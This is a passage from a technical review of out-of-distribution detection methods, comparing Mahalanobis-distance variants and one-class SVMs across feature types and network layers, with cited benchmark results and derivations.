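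Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 ImageNet networks on eight novel datasets, for 376 network-dataset pairs. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score on 83% of the pairs. It was the best of 21 detectors on 34%, more often than any other, while the plain score was the best on 6%. However, the average gap between its error and the best detector's was 7.2 thousandths of AUGRC, compared with 4.6 for NNGuide, which multiplies a logit-based score by similarity to the nearest training features. Mahalanobis++ had the smallest average gap of any single detector on the ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT-B/16 networks but not on the ResNet-50s. This choice of networks favored Mahalanobis++ less than Müller and Hein's did, because 16 of the 47 were ResNet-50s with different training recipes.

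The advantage of Mahalanobis++ also appeared on features learned without class labels. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained linear classifiers on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and Mahalanobis++ was in the leading group for far-OOD data on three of the four familiar datasets.

They also tested whether feature geometry can identify good detectors for a new network. Their eight measurements describe neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of each class shrink towards the class mean and the means line up with the classifier's weights. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. A model fitted to VGG-13 networks used the measurements alone to recommend about eight detectors for each new ResNet-18. Compared with any single fixed choice, the best of those eight reduced the gap to the best detector overall by 55% to 80%.

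The recommendations were much less useful for other kinds of networks. On the 47 ImageNet networks, the average gap was 1.05 for the recommended detectors and 1.25 for the same number chosen at random, but the difference between the averages was not statistically significant. On the fine-tuned vision transformers, random choice did better, with a gap of 2.08 against 3.01 for the recommended detectors.

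## What class labels add

Class labels can help train the network and fit the detector to the network's features, and known novel examples can help tune the detector's settings. Papers sometimes call a detector unsupervised when it avoids only one of these three uses of human supervision. For example, a score fitted without labels to an ordinary classifier's features still depends on the labels that trained the classifier.

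| Detector | Labels train the network | Labels fit the detector | Novel examples tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis method of 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain class-conditional Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-class SVM on NovelCraft | Yes | No | Yes |
| One Gaussian for all of a classifier's features | Yes | No | No |
| One Gaussian for all self-supervised features | No | No | No |

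### One Gaussian for all classes

Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores the classes when fitting. This marginal score is

d₀(h) = (h − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the average of all the training features and Σ₀ is the covariance of their deviations from μ₀. Differences between class means now count as ordinary variation, so Σ₀ is larger than the shared covariance Σ:

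Σ₀ = Σ + Σ_c (N_c/N)(μ_c − μ₀)(μ_c − μ₀)ᵀ.

With K classes, the added term has a rank of at most K − 1, and this limits how far the two scores can differ. To see why, rescale and rotate the features so that Σ becomes the identity matrix and the class means differ along at most K − 1 of the new axes. Call these axes the class directions and the rest the residual directions. Let zⱼ be the input's coordinate on axis j and m_cj the coordinate of class mean c, both measured from μ₀, and let bⱼ be the variance of the class means along that axis. Then

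d_c(h) = Σ_class (zⱼ − m_cj)² + Σ_residual zⱼ²

d₀(h) = Σ_class zⱼ²/(1 + bⱼ) + Σ_residual zⱼ².

The residual sums are identical. With ten classes and 512 features, the class-conditional and marginal scores share at least 503 of their 512 terms.

Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the class-conditional and marginal scores on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as novel data. Both reached an AUROC of 93.92%. Adding earlier layers raised the class-conditional score's AUROC to 98.37% and the marginal score's to 98.33%. Adding input perturbation as well raised them to 99.14% and 99.10%. In 18 combinations of network, familiar data and novel data, with both additions tuned on the novel dataset being tested, the two never differed by more than 0.8 points.

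Kamoi and Kobayashi call a sum over only some of the eigenvectors a partial score. Their class-conditional version did better with components 10 to 512 (94.05%) than with components 1 to 9 (88.09%). To see how much each group contributes to classification, they trained a logistic regression on each. The first nine components gave an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as all 512 together. Components 10 to 512 gave 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. This experiment left the class means in the features, so the comparable detection result is the marginal score's 93.94% on components 10 to 512. Components that are nearly useless for telling the classes apart were therefore enough to detect the house numbers.

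This undermines the original motivation for the Mahalanobis score as a form of classification confidence. It also suggests combining the score with a detector that does use confidence. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned on SVHN and tested the CIFAR-10 ResNet on LSUN, ODIN reached 81.1%, the marginal score 88.1% and the two combined 96.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, however, adding ODIN lowered the marginal score's AUROC from 76.7% to 56.4%.

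Fitting without labels had mixed effects when the tuning data and the test data differed. On the same CIFAR-100 network, the score fitted without labels reached 76.7%, compared with 43.4% for the class-conditional score. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the class-conditional score did better, with 98.4% against 93.0%. Labels also helped detect some adversarial examples. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for a very small change that alters the prediction, the result on the CIFAR-100 ResNet was 85.3% with labels and 73.5% without.

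Low-variance directions may be useful only in ordinary classifiers. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested networks trained for metric learning, which classify an image by its distance to a few examples. With one set of handwritten characters as familiar data and another as novel data, Euclidean distance beat the marginal score on both metric-learning networks (84.7% against 80.3%, and 72.4% against 57.5%). On an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, Euclidean distance scored 47.5% and the marginal score 80.7%.

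### The relative score

House numbers are easy to tell from the photographs in CIFAR-10. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied novel inputs that resemble the familiar ones much more closely. They fitted both Gaussian models and subtracted one distance from the other:

r(h) = min_c d_c(h) − d₀(h).

Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, this relative Mahalanobis score is the logarithm of the ratio of the input's density under the best-fitting class to its density under the overall distribution of the features. An input gets a low score if some class fits it much better than the overall distribution of familiar data does. The score requires no extra settings or novel examples.

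Ren and colleagues first tested networks trained from scratch. The genomics benchmark contains DNA sequences from 10 familiar and 60 novel classes of bacteria.

| Familiar and novel data | Plain | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

On all three tasks, softmax confidence did better than the plain score but worse than the relative score, though the relative score led by less than a point on the two image tasks.

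Splitting the plain score by eigenvector, for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, suggests why it is weak. Novel images had clearly larger distances along the 120 directions of greatest variance. Along the remaining directions, novel and familiar images had similar average distances, but these distances still made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference. A partial score restricted to the first 76 directions reached 79.72%, close to the relative score, but choosing 76 required the novel images. Leaving out the leading directions instead made detection worse.

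A simulation by Ren and colleagues isolates the effect. It has 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the two familiar classes have means of −1 and 1, and the novel inputs are centered on −3 and 3. The other features have a mean of zero for both familiar and novel inputs. The plain score reached an AUROC of only 83.13%, although the novel inputs lie eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. That gap adds 64 to the squared distance, but the squared distance already has a standard deviation of about 45 among familiar inputs. The relative score removed the shared variation and separated familiar from novel inputs perfectly.

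The relative score was also more stable during training. On the genomics data, the plain score reached 66.19% after 50,000 training steps and fell to 53.10% by step 500,000, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. Picking the most accurate network could therefore result in a poor plain score. The relative score improved along with the accuracy and then leveled off.

The subtraction can also use densities other than Gaussians. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which model a density by transforming a simple distribution, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 76.10% to 78.34%.

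### What the subtraction discards

Because the class-conditional and marginal scores have the same residual terms, subtraction cancels those terms exactly:

r(h) = min_c Σ_class [(zⱼ − m_cj)² − zⱼ²/(1 + bⱼ)].

With K classes, the relative score depends on at most K − 1 directions in feature space. For ten classes and 512 features, it is unaffected by at least 503 of the 512 directions, even if a novel input is unusual along them.

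In the earlier two-class example, the class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the shared covariance is diag(4, 0.25). The overall mean is (2, 0). The class means have a variance of 4 along the first feature, so the marginal covariance is diag(8, 0.25).

| Point | Class-conditional | Marginal | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.5 | −0.5 |
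| (−6, 0) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| (0, 200) | 160,000 | 160,000.5 | −0.5 |

The plain score ranks (0, 2) as far more novel than (2, 0), but the relative score reverses that order. The second feature cancels out of the relative score, so (0, 2) and even (0, 200) score the same as the class mean (0, 0). If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, a threshold of about 0.8 accepts 95% of familiar inputs. With that threshold, the detector flags (2, 0), which is only ambiguous between two familiar classes, but accepts (0, 200), which is 400 standard deviations from any familiar input.

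Softmax confidence misses the same inputs in this example. It is also nearly 100% at (−6, 0), where the relative score is high enough to flag the input because it still measures unusual distances along the class directions.

The result of the simulation with 1,024 features also depends on which feature distinguishes the novel inputs. If they kept the familiar values of the first feature and moved eight standard deviations along the second, the plain score would still reach about 83%, but the relative score would fall to about 50%.

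*WDiscOOD* (2023) scores an input using both the feature directions that distinguish the classes and the remaining directions. It separates the two with whitened linear discriminant analysis, which first rescales the features by their within-class covariance. The paper reports that the remaining directions detect novel inputs well compared with other subspace methods. Fitting the method to 200,000 of ImageNet's more than a million training images gave nearly the best performance.

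### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about low-variance directions partly because their novel inputs differ from the familiar ones in different ways. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the features of house numbers vary more than those of CIFAR-10 images even along low-variance directions. Such differences add up across directions. If novel features had 10% more variance in each of 503 residual directions, the sum over those directions would average 553 instead of 503. With Gaussian features, that alone would give an AUROC of about 86%, although any single direction would distinguish novel from familiar inputs poorly.

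CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs of different things, so their images are more likely to match in the residual directions. Ren and colleagues' Wide ResNet has 640 features, which leaves at least 541 residual directions for 100 classes. If novel and familiar images have the same Gaussian distribution in those directions, the directions add only random variation, with a standard deviation of about 33. The marginal score's results fit this account, with 93.92% on the house numbers but 52.88%, barely above chance, for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

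The effect of labels also depends on the number of classes. Labels affect up to 99 terms of the score when CIFAR-100 is the familiar dataset and up to nine when CIFAR-10 is. Dropping the labels lowered the AUROC from 88.49% to 83.81% when CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 was novel, and by 22 points when the datasets were swapped.

The way the network learned its features can also affect which score performs best. Ren and colleagues tested pretrained networks before and after fine-tuning them on the familiar classes. Their tests included CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot, and a genomics task, for which they pretrained the language model BERT on DNA.

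| Network | Familiar and novel data | Plain, before | Relative, before | Plain, after | Relative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% |
| BiT (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 94.57% | 94.94% |
| BERT | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | 97.92% | 97.62% |
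| BERT | Genomics | 48.46% | 60.36% | 55.87% | 72.04% |

Before fine-tuning, only the detector used the familiar data's labels, and the relative score was better every time. After fine-tuning, the plain score was better on three of the five tasks. With the vision transformer and CIFAR-10 as familiar data, the relative score ordered 1.18% of pairs wrongly, about nine times the plain score's 0.13%, although the differences after fine-tuning look small. The table omits BiT's results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 because the paper prints the same figures before and after fine-tuning, probably by mistake.

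Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help separate the classes, so there is less noise to subtract. The residual directions of the fine-tuned transformer may also contain useful information about novel images, so subtracting them could make detection worse. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The relative score is thus a reasonable choice when the expected novel inputs are new classes of the same kind of data and the network has not been fine-tuned on the familiar classes. Using it alone is risky when inputs may come from an entirely different source, because such inputs can differ from the familiar data by any amount along directions the score does not measure. Running the marginal score as well would cover those directions.

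### One SVM boundary or one per class

The same choice arises for the one-class SVM. A single SVM can enclose the features of all classes, or a separate SVM can enclose each class. With separate SVMs, the detector accepts an input if at least one SVM accepts it, and the novelty score is −max_c g_c(h), where g_c is the decision function for class c.

A single SVM can sometimes separate the classes without labels, because an RBF boundary can be in several pieces. But it can also accept inputs that lie between the classes and belong to neither. If each of two classes is practically a single point, one SVM fitted to both gives them equal weights, and it accepts the midpoint when the distance between them is less than about 1.56/√γ, so a wider kernel makes this more likely. With labels, a separate SVM can be fitted to each class, and both would reject the midpoint at any kernel width.

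Fitting a separate SVM to each class also protects rare classes. A single SVM with ν = 0.05 may leave up to 5% of the training data outside its boundary, which could include every example of a class that makes up 3% of the data. With separate SVMs at the same ν, at most 5% of each class's training examples can fall outside that class's boundary.

Taking the best score can also hide how close an input is to familiar data. The score g_c cannot fall below −ρ_c, where ρ_c is the offset for class c, so the best score cannot fall below the negative of the smallest offset. Suppose a compact class has an offset of 0.9 and a widely spread one has 0.2. An input far from both classes gets a best score of −0.2. An input that is far from the spread class but has g_c = −0.25 for the compact class also gets −0.2, although it is much closer to familiar data. Dividing each kernel sum by its own offset before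 comparing the classes would avoid this tie.

In *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, Perera and Patel (2019) included a one-class SVM method that takes the maximum score over the known classes, apparently with one SVM per class. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on about half the classes in each dataset and used the rest as novel data.

| Dataset | Known classes | One-class SVMs | Highest class activation |
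|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 128 | 57.6% | 82.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 100 | 55.4% | 93.1% |
| Stanford Dogs | 60 | 54.2% | 76.6% |
| FounderType-200 (Chinese fonts) | 100 | 62.7% | 84.1% |

The SVMs did only slightly better than chance on the first three datasets, and thresholding the network's highest class activation did far better on all four. A shortage of examples may explain part of this, since each bird class had only about 15 training images, but it cannot explain the result for fonts, where each class had more than 3,000. The description of this baseline omits the kernel width and ν, so poor settings could also be responsible.

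In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) tested a one-class SVM with a single RBF boundary around all classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and tuned the detectors on images of random noise. Against scenes from the Places dataset, the SVM scored 82.8%, about the same as softmax confidence at 82.3%. Against the other 500 ImageNet classes, it scored 69.6%, compared with 78.5% for softmax confidence. Ignoring the labels therefore hurt detection more for the near-OOD classes, as it did with the Mahalanobis scores.

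The SVM reached 94.4% on the Places scenes when the network had been trained to separate background images from the known classes. Roady and colleagues conclude that a single boundary that ignores the classes can be enough. But the background images also came from Places, so the network had already seen images much like the novel ones. On the other 500 ImageNet classes, the SVM improved only to 73.7%.

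A compromise is to fit one SVM to all the features and set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Guarrera and colleagues included a one-class SVM when they tested per-class thresholds, but they chose its settings by a grid search on familiar and novel test data. Neither Roady and colleagues nor Perera and Patel compared a single SVM with per-class SVMs on the same features, so their results do not show which is better.

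### Features learned without labels

The network itself can also be trained without labels. Many autoencoder-based detectors treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found that this method can fail badly. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros reconstructed some other digits with less error than about half of the zeros in the test set.

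Their explanation is that such digits can be compressed well but land far from the training data in the compressed space. They therefore added the Mahalanobis distance from the average compressed vector to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar images. This needs no labels or novel examples. When each digit in turn was the familiar class, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 86.1% to 91.2% for the digit 3 but fell from 92.0% to 80.2% for the digit 5. Denouden and colleagues used the compressed size that worked best for reconstruction error alone, which was only two numbers for the digit 5.

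Self-supervised features work on harder images. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) trained a ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss on all the familiar images, scaled the features to unit length and computed Mahalanobis distances. SSD is designed for familiar data with many unlabeled classes, whereas Sohn and colleagues used similar features for a single familiar class.

SSD can replace class labels with clusters, which k-means finds in the training features. The score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any cluster, with a separate covariance matrix for each. With a single cluster, this is the marginal Mahalanobis score. More clusters helped when the features came from the network's first three blocks, but a single cluster was best for the last block, which performed best overall. One reason may be that splitting 50,000 images into ten clusters leaves only about 5,000 for each covariance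 matrix.

Sehwag and colleagues compared it with a network trained on class labels for the same number of passes through the data. For the supervised network, they also used a Mahalanobis score, fitted with clusters or true labels, whichever did better.

| Familiar data | Novel data | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.5% | 93.8% |
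| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9% | 98.8% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8% | 84.0% |

The self-supervised features did better in 13 of the 18 pairings with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10 as familiar data, equally well in two and worse in three. STL-10 has only 5,000 labeled training images, and the self-supervised network did better in all six STL-10 pairings. The results for ImageNet are unclear because the same figures appear under opposite methods in two of the paper's tables.

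With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as novel data, the directions of greatest variance in SSD's features separated the two datasets least. In the supervised features that Ren and colleagues examined, with CIFAR-100 as familiar data and CIFAR-10 as novel data, the directions of greatest variance separated them best. The plain score's near-OOD failure is therefore not a general property of closely related datasets.

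Coarse labels can also hurt supervised detectors. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five or two groups, existing detectors performed considerably worse. SSD does not use the labels, so the merging did not affect it.

They also measured the value of adding different kinds of supervision. Labels can enter the contrastive loss by treating images of the same class as matching pairs. Known novel images can enter the score, which then becomes the distance to the familiar data minus the distance to a Gaussian fitted to the novel images. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and CIFAR-10 as novel data, the AUROCs were:

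| Information added to the unlabeled familiar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Class labels in the contrastive loss | 71.0% or 72.1% |
| One novel image per novel class | 74.8% |
| Five novel images per novel class | 78.3% |
| 1,000 novel images | 89.4% |

Both figures in the second row come from the paper. The 50,000 class labels improved the Mahalanobis score less than about 50 novel images did. The labels were more useful for training a small classifier on the same features, which reached 78.3% with softmax confidence. Most of the gain from the 50 images depended on how the covariance was estimated. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage alone raised the AUROC to 77.1%, and adding altered copies of the images produced the rest of the gain.

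Novel images help only if later novel inputs resemble them, and even then they don't always help. With STL-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as novel data, using five images per novel class lowered the AUROC from 94.8% to 90.0%.

### The spread of distances across classes

The class-conditional score keeps the smallest distance and throws the others away. *MahaVar* uses all of them. Kim and Yoon, who developed it, observed that a familiar input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas a novel input tends to be at more similar distances from all of them. The variance of the distances across classes is therefore usually higher for familiar inputs. On features scaled to unit length, their novelty score is

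S(x) = min_c d_c − α Var_c(d_c),

where Var_c is the variance over the K classes and α ≥ 0 sets its weight.

The justification comes from ideal neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to a single point and all class means are equally far apart. If the squared distance between any two means is q, a familiar input has one squared distance of 0 and K − 1 of q, with variance (K − 1)q²/K². For ten classes and q = 100, this is 900. An input equally far from every class mean has zero variance. Real features only approximate this pattern, so *MahaVar* also proves bounds for familiar features within a limited distance of their class means.

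Like the relative score, the variance term depends only on the class directions, because every d_c contains the same residual sum and adding a constant to all the distances does not change their variance. *MahaVar* keeps the residual sum in its first term, so it can still detect an input that departs along the residual directions. In the two-class example, the distances from (0, 2) to the class means are 16 and 20, with a variance of 4. With α = 0.05, (0, 2) scores 15.8 and (2, 0) scores 1, so they rank in the same order as under the plain score.

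The example also shows why α has to be small. The distances from (−6, 0) are 9 and 25, with a variance of 64, because moving outwards along a class direction increases the gap between the distances. With α = 0.2, this point would score −3.8, lower than the −0.8 of the class mean (0, 0). Scaling the features to unit length reduces this problem because it limits how far out inputs can move.

On ImageNet, averaged over three networks and five novel datasets, the results were:

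| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance alone | 59.91% | 88.90% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 80.24% | 62.86% |
| Plain Mahalanobis with variance | 86.76% | 52.33% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 47.42% |
| *MahaVar* | 88.64% | 44.74% |

Variance is a weak detector by itself, but it improves the distance score when the two are combined. It adds 6.5 points of AUROC to the plain score but only 0.9 points to Mahalanobis++, so scaling the features already provides much of the improvement. *MahaVar* raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ from 82.75% to 83.80% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.80% to 91.12% on CIFAR-10.

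The gain depends on having enough features for the number of classes, because K equally spaced class means need at least K − 1 dimensions. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, AUROC improved by about 1.2 points on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and on a Swin transformer with 1,024. On a vision transformer with 768 features, it improved by only 0.3 points.

Kim and Yoon used a validation set that included novel images to choose α, and settled on values between 0.05 and 0.1 for the three ImageNet networks. Raising α to 0.2 on the ResNet-50 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%. They also tried a ratio-based score, which has no α to tune. On the ResNet-50, its AUROC was 88.40% and its FPR95 was 39.96%, slightly better than the tuned version's 88.24% and 41.27%. The benefit of using all the distances therefore does not seem to depend on tuning with novel examples, at least on that network.

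## Choice of layer and direct comparisons of the two detectors

A one-class SVM with a very wide kernel and rescaled features ranks inputs in nearly the same way as the Mahalanobis score. This similarity helps explain when the choice between the two detectors can matter. It doesn't help in choosing which layer's features to use, and in several studies the choice of layer changed the results more than the choice of detector.

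### The wide-kernel limit

Whitening multiplies each feature vector h by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is Σ⁻¹. For z = Σ^(−1/2)h, the ordinary squared distance between two whitened vectors is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the originals:

‖z_a − z_b‖² = (a − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − b).

When γ is very small, the RBF kernel exp(−γ‖z_a − z_b‖²) is close to 1 − γ‖z_a − z_b‖². The SVM's weights αᵢ add up to 1, so its kernel sum becomes

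Σᵢ αᵢk(zᵢ, z) ≈ 1 − γ Σᵢ αᵢ‖z − zᵢ‖² = 1 − γ(‖z − m‖² + V),

with m = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ and V = Σᵢ αᵢ‖zᵢ − m‖². V is the same for every test input, so only ‖z − m‖² affects the ranking. In the limit, the SVM therefore ranks inputs by their Mahalanobis distance to m, a weighted mean of its support vectors.

Under the same approximation, minimizing the SVM's dual objective amounts to maximizing V, which is the dual problem of SVDD without a kernel. The weighted mean m is therefore the center of the smallest ball that contains the whitened features, except those that ν allows outside. At ν = 1, all weights are equal and m is the ordinary average. In that case, if Σ is the marginal covariance, the SVM ranks inputs in the same order as the marginal Mahalanobis score.

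A smaller ν can move m away from the average. With training values of −1, 0 and 4 and ν = 1/3, the two end values each get a weight of one half, so m is 1.5, while the average is 1. The SVM ranks −1.2 as more novel than 3.5, because −1.2 is 2.7 from m and 3.5 is 2.0 from m. Their distances from the average are 2.2 and 2.5, so ranking by those distances would make 3.5 the more novel value.

Suppose we train a separate one-class SVM with ν = 1 for each class, on features whitened by the shared covariance. The kernel sum for class c is about 1 − γ(d_c + V_c), where d_c is the input's squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean and V_c is the average squared distance of the class's training features from that mean. If V_c is equal for all classes, ranking inputs by their largest kernel sum gives the class-conditional Mahalanobis ranking.

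Without whitening, the limit for a wide kernel is the Euclidean distance to m. The best SVM on NovelCraft had a kernel wide enough to be close to this limit. Rippel and colleagues compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances on photographs of industrial products and found that using the Euclidean distance can make detection much worse.

### What a narrower kernel adds

*One-Class Classification* (2013), a review, reports that a wider kernel gives SVDD fewer support vectors and a more spherical region. Narrower kernels let the boundary follow the data. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), kernels help when the data have several clusters or non-convex shapes.

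For example, suppose the training features are spread evenly around a circle of radius r. The empty center of the circle has a marginal Mahalanobis score of 0, the lowest possible. A one-class SVM gives all the features equal weight and rejects the center once γr² exceeds about 1.36, where the kernel value between the center and the circle is about 0.26.

In high dimensions this advantage can disappear. With 512 independent Gaussian features of equal variance, nearly every vector lies at about the same distance r from the mean. Any two vectors are nearly at right angles as seen from the mean, so the squared distance between them is about 2r². The kernel sum is about exp(−γr²) at the mean but only exp(−2γr²) at a new familiar input, so no value of γ lets the SVM reject the mean and still accept new familiar inputs. For a single round Gaussian cloud and ν = 1, symmetry makes the kernel sum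 depend only on distance from the mean, so with enough training data the two detectors agree at any kernel width. On whitened features, a real difference between the detectors requires several clusters, curved shapes or other departures from a Gaussian.

The flexible boundary also has drawbacks. According to the 2013 review, it needs more data, and SVDD starts rejecting familiar examples in sparse regions when density varies widely. SVDD uses a single kernel width for all regions, a limitation similar to the Mahalanobis score's use of one shared covariance for all classes.

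### Assumptions, storage and cost

The numbers in the last two rows below are for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, ten classes and 512 features. The SVM has ν = 0.1 and therefore at least 5,000 support vectors.

| | One-class SVM, one boundary | Class-conditional Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One kernel width suits the whole familiar region | Gaussian classes with one shared covariance |
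| Class labels | Not needed | Needed |
| Settings | ν, γ and the feature scaling | None, or a shrinkage constant |
| Work per test input | One distance per support vector | One whitening step and one distance per class |
| Numbers stored | At least 2.56 million | 0.27 million |
| Multiplications per input | At least 2.56 million | About 0.27 million |

The SVM needs less computation than the Mahalanobis detector when it has fewer than about 522 support vectors, the number of features plus the number of classes. This is possible with a small ν and a wide kernel. A nearest-neighbor detector needs the most computation of the three because it compares each input with stored training examples, which is partly why Bolluyt and Comaniciu rule it out for their purposes. An exact search of 50,000 stored images would take 25.6 million multiplications. All three detectors need little computation compared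 with running a large network.

### The case for an early layer

Both detectors usually use features from the penultimate layer. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, argue for using an early layer instead. The last layers learn to separate the familiar classes, so the familiar data form many clusters there, and a detector has to distinguish novel inputs from each of them. An early layer responds to general properties of the images, and they argue that the familiar data form a single cluster there, with the novel inputs around it.

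Their method tests every layer:

1. For each training image, average the absolute values in each channel of the layer, which gives one number per channel.
2. Fit a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel and ν = 0.001 to these vectors.
3. Measure the detection error on familiar test images and on one novel dataset, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images.
4. Keep the layer with the lowest error.

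For a 44-layer ResNet, the best position was the 13th residual layer on CIFAR-10 and the ninth on CIFAR-100. For a VGG-16, it was the second convolutional layer on CIFAR-10 and the first pooling layer on CIFAR-100.

The SVM is trained without novel images, but step 3 needs them. Abdelzad and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet to choose the layers for the CIFAR networks and then included it among the test datasets. They defend this by showing that they would have chosen layer 13 of the CIFAR-10 ResNet with any of four novel datasets. Three of the four, however, consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The evidence for the single cluster is also weak, because it comes from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances.

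Shrinking the images may have made them easy to detect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the usual linear interpolation leaves severe artifacts. They reran the early-layer SVM with Lanczos interpolation, which is smoother, and chose the layer using another set of photographs, iSUN. With a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the SVM's AUROC on LSUN was 88.0%, compared with 98.2% in the original paper. Resizing cannot be the only reason for the drop, because the AUROC also fell on SVHN, from 97.3% to 91.7%, and SVHN images are already 32 by 32 pixels.

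### An SVM at every layer

Wang and colleagues attach a one-class SVM to each of many layers instead of choosing one layer, and use the largest of the SVMs' scores as the novelty score. They fix ν at 0.001 and standardize the features. They choose γ from up to ten values between 0.001 and 1, using artificial novel examples generated from the edge of the training data. They also fine-tune the network to lower the SVM objectives and the classification loss together, so the detector is not purely post-hoc.

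Their results are uneven across single layers. The table gives AUROCs for a VGG-16 on a mixture of five novel datasets: LSUN, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, textures and plain-color images.

| SVM | CIFAR-10 familiar | CIFAR-100 familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 60.2% | 51.9% |
| Layer 3 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| Layer 9 | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| Layer 12 | 89.2% | 37.8% |
| Layer 13 (last) | 91.6% | 73.5% |
| Largest score over all layers | 93.7% | 85.3% |

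With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, detection performance peaked near the start of the network and again at the end. The two peaks came from different novel data, with layer 5 best for house numbers and the last layer best for LSUN's scenes. SVMs on early layers mostly caught images with unusual colors and textures, while those on late layers caught unfamiliar objects and scenes.

In six combinations of network and familiar data, taking the largest score across layers beat the rerun early-layer SVM by 2.4 to 13.7 points of average AUROC. Most of the gain came from the simpler images. On LSUN, the method did worse than plain softmax confidence in five of the six combinations. One likely reason is that a false alarm from any layer can override a correct low score from the layer best suited to the input. The scores are also only roughly comparable between layers, because an SVM's novelty score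 cannot exceed its offset ρ, which differs from layer to layer.

### The best layer depends on the kind of novelty

The Mahalanobis score is just as sensitive to the choice of layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed it after every operation in networks trained on chest X-rays. They pasted gray squares or white rings onto familiar scans. The two artifacts were easiest to detect at different depths, and weighting the layers to best detect one made detection of the other worse.

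They then tested two real kinds of novelty. In the first, the network was trained only on scans without medical devices, and the novel scans showed pacemakers. In the second, it was trained only on men's scans, and the novel scans were women's. Their Mahalanobis score uses a separate covariance for each class.

| AUROC | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG-16 | Women's scans, ResNet-18 | Women's scans, VGG-16 |
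|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Equal sum over layers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Equal sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Best single position | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

The last hidden layer was barely better than chance, and leaving it out of the sum improved every result. Performance at the best layer is an upper limit, since that layer was chosen using the novel scans. When Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the ResNet-18 into four consecutive parts, pacemakers were easiest to detect in the fourth and women's scans in the third, so the best layer was not an early one.

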